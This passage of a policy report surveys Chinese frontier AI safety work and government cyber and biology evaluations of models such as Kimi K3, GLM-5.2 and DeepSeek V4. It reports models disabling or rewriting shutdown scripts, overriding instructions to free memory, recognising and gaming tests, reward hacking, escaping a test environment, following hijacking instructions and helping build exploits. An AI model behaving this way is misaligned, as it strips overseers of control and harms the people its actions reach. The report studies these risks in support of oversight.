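Private testing can reduce risk if the company tests for the right things and acts on what it finds, but outsiders may be unable to tell a careful company from a careless one. If DeepSeek reported that a model gave no help with pathogens in its internal tests, foreign governments would want to know whether a virologist had written the questions and whether the testers had removed the model's trained refusals. Without those details, the report would be only slight evidence of safety.

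### Safety staff inside the companies

One explanation for the lack of published frameworks, given by people who attended the 2026 World AI Conference, is that Chinese frontier laboratories generally appear to treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority of their own (Asia Society, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Several people also argued that American limits on computing power leave the laboratories with less of it for testing and evaluation.

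The complaint about computing power is plausible for large tests of agents, which can take a lot of it. A chip shortage may explain why a company runs fewer tests, since it may have to choose between a month of safety testing and another training run. But writing down which results would stop a release takes hardly any computing power, so the shortage doesn't explain why a company has no policy on what to do with the results.

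Alibaba has one team working on the safety of the Qwen models and another on security across the company. The institute found no clear governance structure for safety and no channel for whistleblowers at Z.ai. It urged all three Chinese companies to publish a whistleblowing policy.

ByteDance has set up or announced two units in 2026 that are easy to confuse. In August, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) described one of them, a new top-level department under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive. It ranks alongside Seed, the group that builds ByteDance's models. Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* translates the name as "data and security". The department's main work is buying, creating, cleaning and checking training data for all of ByteDance's foundation models. It grew partly out of a 2023 data team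 that had some security and compliance staff, and the combined organisation has around 1,000 people. It may well keep poisoned or illegal material out of the training data, but Cheng mentions no work on deception, weapons or loss of control.

In December 2024, ByteDance promised through Volcano Engine to establish a specialised team for AI risk assessment. It may have technically kept that promise with staff who handled content and data security. Its model developers at Seed did not announce a department for the risks of advanced AI until October, nearly two years later, when they announced one devoted to safety and alignment.

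## What Chinese safety research and testing covers

ByteDance's new department joins a field where most published work comes from outside the companies. State laboratories, universities and Concordia AI test Chinese models for several dangers the registration test leaves out, including help with pathogens, hacking ability and resistance to shutdown. No rule requires developers to act on the results, so this work reduces risk only when they choose to use it.

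### How the Shanghai framework sorts models

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sorts models into three zones. A developer can deploy a green-zone model routinely as long as it keeps monitoring the risk. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model reaches the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are specific scenarios that could lead to them.

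Assessors classify a model's risk by considering together the setting in which people use it, the person or fault that could cause harm, and the ability that makes the harm possible. Suppose a model is good at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures for growing viruses. The risk is modest if only vetted biologists can use it through a monitored service, but higher if anyone can download it. The model could then help someone who wants to start an outbreak but can't work out why their experiments keep failing.

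The framework has separate lines for each danger, so it avoids a serious flaw in the registration test, which a model can pass on its average score even if it fails every question on one subject. But it is a poor fit for a country whose developers publish their models' weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that even in the second version, the main precautions in the yellow zone are checking who the users are, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where people deploy the model. A developer loses all three when it releases the weights.

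Concordia AI and Z.ai wrote this companion framework together and published it in November 2026. It keeps the red and yellow lines but recommends a larger margin of safety for open models. Testers should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of a model by training it further, since users can undo its refusals by training it on a small number of harmful examples. The developer of a yellow-zone model should release it in stages, give vetted researchers access first, or offer it only through an API while deciding whether to release the weights. The framework adds a fourth consideration, society's ability to absorb harm. For example, a model that can find software flaws is less dangerous once hospitals and power companies have patched theirs.

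Three of the eight contributors work at Z.ai, so one of China's main developers has now helped describe when a company should hold back a model. But the document makes recommendations to developers in general and doesn't commit Z.ai to thresholds of its own, which the company promised in Seoul to set.

### What the laboratory found

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the original framework to 18 models in a technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Eight of the models were Chinese (all from DeepSeek or Alibaba), nine were American and one was French. No model crossed a red line. Liu, Yu and colleagues (February 2026), from the same laboratory, updated the assessment of five of the seven risk areas by testing 13 newer models, eight Chinese and five American.

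| Risk area | Verdict in July 2025 | New findings in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | Models solved simpler hacking tasks but failed those that needed long plans |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Most models possibly yellow | No new tests |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive |
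| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | A little flawed training data made models broadly dishonest |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line | Agents could pick up unsafe habits from their own memories and tools |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | New test in which the agent faces repeated threats of termination |
| Collusion between agents | No verdict | No new tests |

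The laboratory's least certain verdict concerns biological and chemical risks, which are among the gravest. In 2025 it tested models for hazardous knowledge in both fields, refusal to share that knowledge, and the ability to correct laboratory procedures. It could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and it wanted more detailed study before going further. The February update did not cover this area, so the question stayed open while the models improved.

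A yellow rating also had little practical effect. Most models were rated yellow for persuasion, which should have meant controlled deployment. But 13 of the 18 models, including all eight Chinese ones, had open weights that anyone could already download, so neither the laboratory nor the developers could control their deployment.

The work on deception is more useful to developers because it identifies a cause they can address. Liu and colleagues found that models became dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5 per cent of their additional training data was bad. Reducing the share of bad examples helped only slightly.

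The researchers also studied how agents change as they gain experience. For example, a customer service agent might store a note whenever a customer gives it a high rating. If refunds earn the best ratings, the agent may start offering them to people who never asked for one, even though nobody attacked it or told it to misbehave. Liu and colleagues found that reminding agents to act safely gave only superficial protection against such drift, which is a concern for developers who hope to control agents with a few lines of instructions.

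To test hacking ability, the laboratory worked with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences on PACEbench, a benchmark in which models attack networks with several computers and real defences. AI Safety in China reported in 2025 that none of seven frontier models got past defences such as web application firewalls in the first tests, and that the researchers concluded models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks. Liu and colleagues expanded the benchmark to 32 environments and found that agents often succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at adjusting their approach after an error.

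These reassuring findings have dated quickly. The February tests ended on 31 January 2026 and covered GLM-4.7, MiniMax-M2.1 and a version of Kimi K2. By August Z.ai was claiming that GLM-5.3 rivalled one of Anthropic's strongest models in cyber defence, and an AI that can find flaws to fix them can usually help an attacker too. None of the 13 models came from DeepSeek, although the laboratory covered China's six other main developers. An annual or half-yearly study can show which dangers deserve attention, but a regulator could not rely on it to judge a model about to be released.

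### Concordia's risk index

Concordia AI tries to keep its results current by repeating its tests. In late 2025 it launched the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models from 15 developers in China and abroad for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. For each danger, a model gets a capability score for what it can do and a safety score for how well its safeguards work. Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index, which rises with the model's capability and falls as its safeguards improve.

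The first results, for the third quarter of 2025, showed that the highest risk index on record had risen over the previous year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks, 17 per cent for chemical risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. Reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, so their risk was higher. Four models outperformed human experts at finding mistakes in biological laboratory procedures.

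Safeguards had not kept up with these abilities. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the time, and 35 per cent refused less than 20 per cent. Concordia also tried 31 methods of jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. Only 40 per cent of models scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them.

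The safest American developers were ahead of every Chinese one, but some Chinese developers were improving. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low risk in all four areas, and they were the only families that always scored above 80 against jailbreaks. The risk index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose early and then fell for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Tencent's Hunyuan had a steep rise in biological risk, and xAI's Grok, an American family, had the sharpest rise in loss-of-control risk.

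A low index can be misleading, however, because a model can earn it either by having strong safeguards or by being too weak to do much harm. If the model is just weak, the low score will probably disappear with the next version. The safety score also measures refusals, which a skilled user can remove from an open model. The capability score alone is therefore a better guide than the index to the risk from a criminal who downloads Qwen or DeepSeek.

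In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse had improved but saw no progress on loss of control. One likely reason is that misuse is easier to train against. A developer can collect thousands of questions about nerve agents and train a model to refuse them. Examples of a model deceiving its operator are harder to collect, especially if the developer isn't looking for them. Concordia's first measurements of loss of control also relied partly on honesty tests, on which 30 per cent of models scored below 50 out of 100. Dishonesty is a sensible warning sign, but honesty tests could miss a model that is honest and still ignores an order to stop.

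After the second version of the platform launched in July 2026, Concordia reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may come from the new version itself, since harder tests or a different scale can change an index without any change in the models. Even so, a Chinese organisation had publicly reported that frontier models had passed one of its own warning levels, less than a year after it started measuring.

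Concordia's other roles are a reason for some caution about its findings. It helped write the Shanghai framework, advises on standards and wrote the open-weight framework with Z.ai, whose models it also rates. There is no sign that these roles have softened its findings, but the findings would be more convincing if a second evaluator repeated the tests. Few other organisations in China publish comparable results.

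### Tests of resistance to shutdown

One such group, Fangcun AI, appeared in October 2026. The Beijing organisation, whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model was safer than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including ones on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when Fangcun warned the model that it was about to be shut down, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests. That fell to 2 per cent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

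The lower figure suggests that the model usually obeys a clear order, which is encouraging. The higher one matters more for safety, since an operator in an emergency may not have time to word the order well. In another test, the model stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Fangcun's explanation was that the model's drive to finish a job could override its caution. A company can find this dangerous without believing that AI wants to survive, because an agent that kills a hospital's backup program to free up memory does the same damage whatever its motive.

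About a month later, Concordia similarly found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 per cent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 per cent of the time with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Those guardrails run on the provider's servers, so a company that downloads the model runs it without them unless it adds its own.

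This result also challenges a choice that Concordia and Z.ai made in their framework for open models. They deliberately left out loss of control because they saw "no substantial evidence" that releasing weights makes it worse, and they promised to add it if such evidence appeared. A gap of 28 percentage points in one shutdown test is evidence of this kind, though it isn't conclusive.

All these figures are harder to interpret because Chinese models have begun to notice when people are testing them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June 2026 that within a few months they had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a test scenario was probably fictional. Fangcun found the same behaviour in V4.1 Flash and warned that the model's results might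 not reflect normal use. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual to pass it, or worse because it thinks nothing real is at stake.

### CAICT's tests

CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry, is closer to the state than either of these groups, and its best-known tests concern code. In 2025 it tested 15 open coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and two from DeepSeek. It rated the risk as controllable for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

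The detailed results were worse than that summary suggests. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced attacks, the models rejected fewer than 40 per cent of requests. By contrast, the registration test requires a model to refuse 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions. A model that refuses a blunt political question may still help someone who presents malware as a programming exercise.

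According to ChinAI, CAICT anonymised most of the results, so a bank choosing among the three companies' models could not find out which two CAICT considered high-risk. CAICT may need anonymity to keep companies taking part, since it relies on the industry alliance to recruit them. But anonymity removes most of the public and customer pressure on a company to fix a high-risk model, and CAICT has no power to order a model off the market.

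The scope of CAICT's tests has also varied. Its first benchmark, in April 2024, included questions about a model's desire for power and its hostility to humanity. An update in May 2025 reported only on hallucinations, and Ding concluded that the scope was shrinking. He later corrected himself because he had missed the tests of coding models. CAICT does study serious misuse, then, but it has been less consistent about loss of control. When it compared foreign and Chinese tests, it found that the foreign ones tended to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while the Chinese ones focused more on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

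CAICT opened another round of tests in 2026. Companies could register in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise results. The programme included the safety of coding models, AI smartphones and automated tests of agents. One test measures how much coding an AI does by itself, which could eventually help officials see how far a developer has automated its research.

Certificates give companies a commercial reason to take part, since a cautious customer may ask to see one. But they are less likely to expose a dangerous model, because a company that expects a poor result can choose not to take part. Zhang Linghan, one of the legal scholars behind the draft AI laws, described the broader system similarly in an interview that ChinAI summarised. She said Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming of frontier models and depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of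 frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

### What the developers publish

Developers could fill some of these gaps, because only they can examine a model throughout its training. In September 2026, for example, DeepSeek released a paper, co-authored by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a high score without doing the task properly. According to DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek paper says AI agents are learning reward hacking during training* (2026), the researchers found that agents were already learning to exploit loopholes instead of solving problems as intended.

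This can happen when a developer trains a coding agent. Suppose the developer gives the agent a broken program and rewards it when the program passes ten tests. The agent is supposed to repair the program, but it would get the same reward for deleting the tests or copying the answer from a file that someone left behind. If training repeatedly rewards such tricks, the agent learns to look for them. As an example of where this can lead, TC260's framework describes models that broke out of a test environment to improve their scores.

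Concordia AI highlighted in October the methods DeepSeek uses to reduce the problem. Reducing it is some of the most useful safety work a developer can do, and it also makes commercial sense, since customers won't pay for an agent that deletes tests. Chinese companies are therefore likely to continue this work without pressure from regulators. They have less reason to study dangers that don't make a product worse, such as a model helping a patient, skilled user make a pathogen.

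Xiaomi, a phone and car maker that also develops AI models, published some of the practice environments it used to train MiMo v2.6. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that in two-thirds of them, the record of earlier code changes leaked information that an agent could exploit. This is a good argument for publication, because outsiders could find the fault only once Xiaomi had released the environments. Similar faults at a more secretive developer would stay hidden.

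CMLKevin and Sun, who organise a safety community in China, estimate that the main Chinese companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. Employees told them that project leaders prefer to assign senior researchers to making models more capable, and that many people consider a slower development cycle too expensive. The organisers are seeking partners and donations to audit training environments themselves, so they have a reason to describe a shortage. Still, their estimate is in line with the ten researchers that ByteDance's Seed team set out to recruit for its new safety unit, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

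Small teams can write good papers, but they would struggle to test every important release for several dangers, fix the problems they find and test again. That may help explain why so few Chinese models come with published safety results.

### Who does the research

The volume of Chinese research has grown much faster than the companies' published testing. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) had found an average of nearly 15 a month. The almost fourfold increase is too large to dismiss as chance, even though a single month can be unusual.

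Most of this research comes from public institutions. Of the 28 key research groups that Concordia identified in 2026, 20 were at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-authored roughly one paper in ten. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for frontier risks, is typical. It has 21 authors from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the academy's university and several safety institutes in Beijing, and none of them lists a frontier developer as an employer. Other Chinese groups have worked on making AI models for protein design safer and on measuring whether agents can copy themselves, according to AI Safety in China.

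University researchers can publish without a company's approval, and their students may later take the ideas to AI companies. But the researchers usually see a model only after its release and can't change how a company trains it. They also can't easily check how a developer uses its strongest model internally.

Safety groups outside universities, the state and the companies have little room to operate. Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers had "basically no money" from Chinese donors, though EconoTimes notes that no figures are available on how much they receive. Foreign charities can't fund them freely, because Chinese law requires those charities to register an office or work through a Chinese partner. An independent evaluator therefore needs paying customers or official support, and either could make it harder to publish a result that embarrasses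 a leading company.

### The association that represents China abroad

The China AI Safety and Development Association, the network that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, was meant to bring some of this expertise together. It hosted a plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in the summer of 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the event. At the same conference, Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Party's leaders on AI that April, warned that an AI able to improve itself could escape human control.

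Foreign officials who want to discuss shutdown tests with Chinese experts can approach the association instead of a dozen institutions, and the experts can take part without committing the Chinese government to anything.

The association is a much weaker evaluator than Britain's institute because it had no staff of its own to test models in 2025. If Shanghai AI Laboratory found a dangerous ability in a new model, the association could arrange a discussion, but it could not order more tests or delay the release. AI Frontiers described the association's main difficulty as turning its ambition into influence. For now, its members have a more direct route to influence through TC260's AI safety group.

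### Whether findings have changed a model before release

There is no public record of a developer changing a model before release because Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI or CAICT found a danger in it. This is largely a matter of timing. The Shanghai researchers chose from models that were already available, and Fangcun used DeepSeek's public service without special access, so their findings could help only with later versions.

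The release of GLM-5.3 comes closest to an exception. Tse and colleagues say Z.ai was concerned that the model could help attackers as well as defenders, so it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then widened access, and published the full weights only after safety evaluations were complete, so testing affected when people could download the model. The account, which Z.ai employees helped write, does not mention any fault that the partners found or any change that Z.ai made as a result.

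Moonshot AI limited the cyberattack abilities of its upgraded Kimi model in October. This is stronger evidence than a new committee or framework because a Chinese developer gave up some capability to reduce a risk. But no published finding from the three evaluators is known to have prompted the decision.

Outside criticism of earlier models may also make later ones safer. Fangcun found V4.1 Flash safer than its predecessors on blackmail, and DeepSeek may have been responding to outside tests of those models. DeepSeek may equally have fixed the problem after its own testing, or by accident while improving something else. Outsiders can't tell which happened without a record of what the company knew and changed.

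The research has had a clearer effect on written policy. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's December 2026 policy on releasing weights refers to red-line categories from the second version of the Shanghai framework. A leading developer has therefore built ideas from a state laboratory and a small consultancy into its own release decisions, although no law required it to. The policy appeared about a week after Concordia's shutdown result, but the timing is probably a coincidence, since a company is unlikely to write and approve 12 pages of rules in a week.

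The policy could also produce the missing evidence. DeepSeek says that future model cards, the documents published with each model, will list the risks it evaluated and explain why it decided to publish the model. A useful card would report, for example, that the model tampered with shutdown scripts in 40 per cent of tests, describe the extra training that followed and give the new rate.

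## What outside tests of Chinese models have found

Many Chinese models have open weights, so British and American officials can run them on their own computers without asking the developer or waiting for documents such as DeepSeek's model cards. The tests these officials have published deal mostly with cyberattacks.

A model's danger to a hospital, for example, depends on whether it could break into the hospital's network and whether it would refuse to try. A model that can't hack doesn't threaten the network even if it never refuses, but its successor might. Concordia AI's risk index combines ability and safeguards in one number, while the government testers mostly measure the two separately. They have found that Chinese models have weak safeguards and hacking abilities months behind those of the best American models.

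### How well Kimi K3 can hack

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. They published the results a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before it was due to release the weights (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

One test used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. The strongest American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The score measures progress through 16 milestones, not the share of attacks that succeed. TechInformed describes the milestones as running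 from reaching the faulty code to "arbitrary code execution", which means attackers can run any program they like on the target. Kimi K3 reached that last milestone on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest American models reached it on 20 on average.

The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The attacker scouts and breaks into a website, steals passwords, moves between machines and finally carries off data. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Step 17 is less than halfway in difficulty, since TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

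The average also obscures the most worrying result, which is that Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The other nine therefore ended at about step 15 on average. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that the model was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had told it to attack and given it access to the network. Given one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to over 40 per cent. But a criminal who doesn't care which company to rob can attack hundreds, and needs only a few of the attacks to succeed.

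Real networks are usually harder to attack than this one. The testers had built a route through it, had no defenders watching, and did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. The assessment was also preliminary. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how they had to host the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone.

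The testers switched off the American models' usual filters to measure the most each model could do. The American scores therefore show what the developer's own staff, or someone who stole the weights, could do with the model. Ordinary customers get the American models with the filters on, while anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets it with no outside filters. So for a criminal choosing between the models on the market, the gap is smaller than the scores suggest, and the weaker Chinese model may be more useful.

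A second evaluator, the security company Irregular, reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3's ability. Irregular ran the model on its own machines and reports in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that it was the first open-weight model to solve one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model, open-weight or closed, had solved any of them. Kimi K3 still solved none of Irregular's hardest tasks, which involve finding new flaws in real software.

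These results are already becoming outdated. In October 2026 researchers at Epoch AI, an American institute that tracks AI progress, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and built working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. In a test three months earlier, the best open-weight model had started from similar patches but had not produced a complete attack on Chrome's engine. The two tests are not directly comparable, because Firefox and Chrome are different targets and the teams may have given their models very different amounts of help and computing time.

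### Whether the safeguards work

Neither Moonshot's training nor Kimi K3's safeguards stopped the model from trying to write exploits or attack the simulated network.

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI gave the model 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI gave it next, which involve much the same work but state no such purpose.

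So the model's refusals depend on how a request is worded. A criminal who asks it to "break into my employer's payroll system" will probably get a refusal, but one who gives it some software and asks for a working exploit will get help. Security staff also ask for exploits to check their own systems, so a model that always refused such requests would be useless to them. Once the weights are public, Z.ai cannot tell security staff from criminals.

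Other testers met even less resistance. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, usually one that involved taking software apart to see how it works, but agreed after the testers asked again a few times.

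All of these tests also make the safeguards look stronger than they are, because the testers left the models' trained refusals in place. CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, since users with the weights can remove the refusals.

The Chinese models have improved at resisting hijacking, in which an outsider takes over an agent that is working for somebody else. For instance, an assistant that sorts a lawyer's email might open a message containing hidden instructions to forward the client files to a stranger. *Red Lines* repeats a well-known American finding, published by CAISI in September 2025, that agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Those instructions were planted in the same way, so the finding shows how easily outsiders could turn the agents against their users, but it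 is weak evidence of whether DeepSeek would help a criminal user. It is also old, and DeepSeek has since replaced the models tested. By July 2026 CAISI could not hijack GLM-5.2 with any of 31 publicly known attacks. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models, though not as long as the American closed ones.

Protection against hijacking is likely to keep improving, because customers want it. It also holds up better than refusals after the weights are released, since a bank that runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers has every reason to keep it. But preventing catastrophic misuse depends mainly on refusals, which a criminal who downloads the same model has every reason to remove.

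The published government tests provide much less evidence about loss of control. However, The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British test environment.

### Biology and chemistry

There is less evidence on biological weapons, and most of it concerns safeguards. CAISI put a private set of sensitive biology questions to GLM-5.2 and several other models. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models did, but far more than the American models, and in greater detail. It answered many of the questions without a jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, which suggests that the crude jailbreaks circulating online are not the main problem.

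CAISI scored whether the model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were right. Confident but wrong instructions for growing a virus would have counted as a failure of the safeguards, even though they might not have helped a terrorist. The results therefore show that Z.ai's safeguards in biology are weaker than those of American developers, but not how much harm the answers could do.

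SaferAI did test ability, and according to The Next Web, it found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind two leading American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in both biology and hacking. It also found that the model refused none of the biology tasks that could serve both medicine and weapons. If that holds up, a capable model with weak safeguards in biology has been free to download since June 2026. But a good score on biology tasks does not show that a beginner could make a pathogen with the model's help. To test that, researchers would need to give some beginners the model and others only a search engine, then compare how far each group got with harmless laboratory work.

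CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 has no test on chemical weapons, which Concordia AI does cover in its index.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag by finding an earlier closed model that performed about as well as each open one. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months before its release. On the long simulated network attack, it matched a model from nearly seven months before. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

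Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag on hacking at six to seven months by October and ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking. Measures of general ability give shorter lags. In May, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its index of overall capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December.

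| Source | Date in 2026 | Ability measured | Open models compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | General | Best open models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September | Length of tasks | Leading open models | 4.4 months |
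| Barry | October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

(The two CAISI figures count from the release of the American model that CAISI considered most similar to the release of GLM-5.2.)

Much of the disagreement comes from what each source measured. A developer may train hard on coding and neglect hacking, so the same model can be three months behind the frontier on coding and seven months behind on hacking. Epoch AI's figures suggest that Chinese models lag further on hacking, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier on hacking than in general, so the pattern does not always hold.

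The figures also depend on which model was tested. Barry's rests on GLM-5.3, and Raschka's on a Kimi model whose hacking ability Moonshot says it reduced on purpose. Raschka's three months is therefore not a measure of how soon a Chinese model will match the best American model at hacking.

Raschka measures the lag by how long ago a closed model first matched the best open model's score, so it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, he counted a lag of 64 days. By 3 December, the lag for the same model was 93 days.

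American progress has been uneven as well. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before those jumps, and AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would make similar ones. The longer lag in October may mean the jump was harder to match.

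A lag in months is also a poor guide to the difference in ability. Raschka calculates that Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind on general benchmarks when its weights were released, but on ExploitBench it achieved none of the 20 or so complete attacks that the strongest American models did. All these sources measure the lag using models that outsiders could test. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so the true distance from the frontier could be greater.

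The lag gives defenders time to prepare. On AISI's figures, a hospital that learns in April what the best closed models can do has until the autumn to repair its systems before a similar model is free to download, but it may need a year to replace old equipment. The attacks are also cheap. AISI estimated that one full attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with the Anthropic models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the cost of one attempt with Anthropic's models, an attacker could make about 70 with DeepSeek's. The extra attempts would help with steps that DeepSeek's model completes occasionally, but not with steps it can never complete.

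### Why weak abilities are poor evidence of safety

Chinese open models have so far been less dangerous than the best American models would be without their filters. The tests suggest that this is mostly because the Chinese models are less capable, not because they have good safeguards, since they hardly ever refused when testers asked for exploits.

Earlier tests fit this explanation. In late 2025, CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it considered the most capable Chinese model at the time. The model solved 40 per cent of Cybench, one of two sets of hacking problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5 per cent and gpt-oss, OpenAI's free open-weight model, solved 49.5 per cent. About eight months later, Kimi K2 Thinking's successor completed an entire simulated network attack, and its safeguards did nothing to prevent it. Judged by its test results alone, the older model might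 have seemed fairly safe. CAISI did find one kind of restriction that worked in the older model. It repeated about 26 per cent of the Communist Party's talking points when asked questions in Chinese, against 7 per cent in English.

The size of the lag depends on several things that have little to do with how carefully Chinese companies work, including the pace of American releases and the supply of advanced chips, which MiniMax's founder blamed for M4's shortcomings. If Anthropic and OpenAI released nothing new for six months, Chinese models would probably catch up considerably, with no change in their safeguards.

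A third is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 was so much better at general work than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a developer copying Fable's answers would collect plenty of good code but few good exploits. If that happened with Kimi K3, an American company's safeguard limited its hacking ability.

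That theory is plausible but unproven, and it does not fit every Chinese model. By CAISI's measure, GLM-5.2 was at least as close to the frontier in hacking as in other subjects. The protection would also be fragile, because a Chinese developer that wanted a model that was better at hacking could train it directly on practice networks, where it would learn from its own successes and would not need answers from American models.

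The lag still has some safety value because it gives Chinese officials and companies the chance to learn from American accidents, as the favourable view of Chinese safeguards assumes. But a government that relied on the lag would need Chinese developers to stay behind, and both they and Beijing are trying to catch up.

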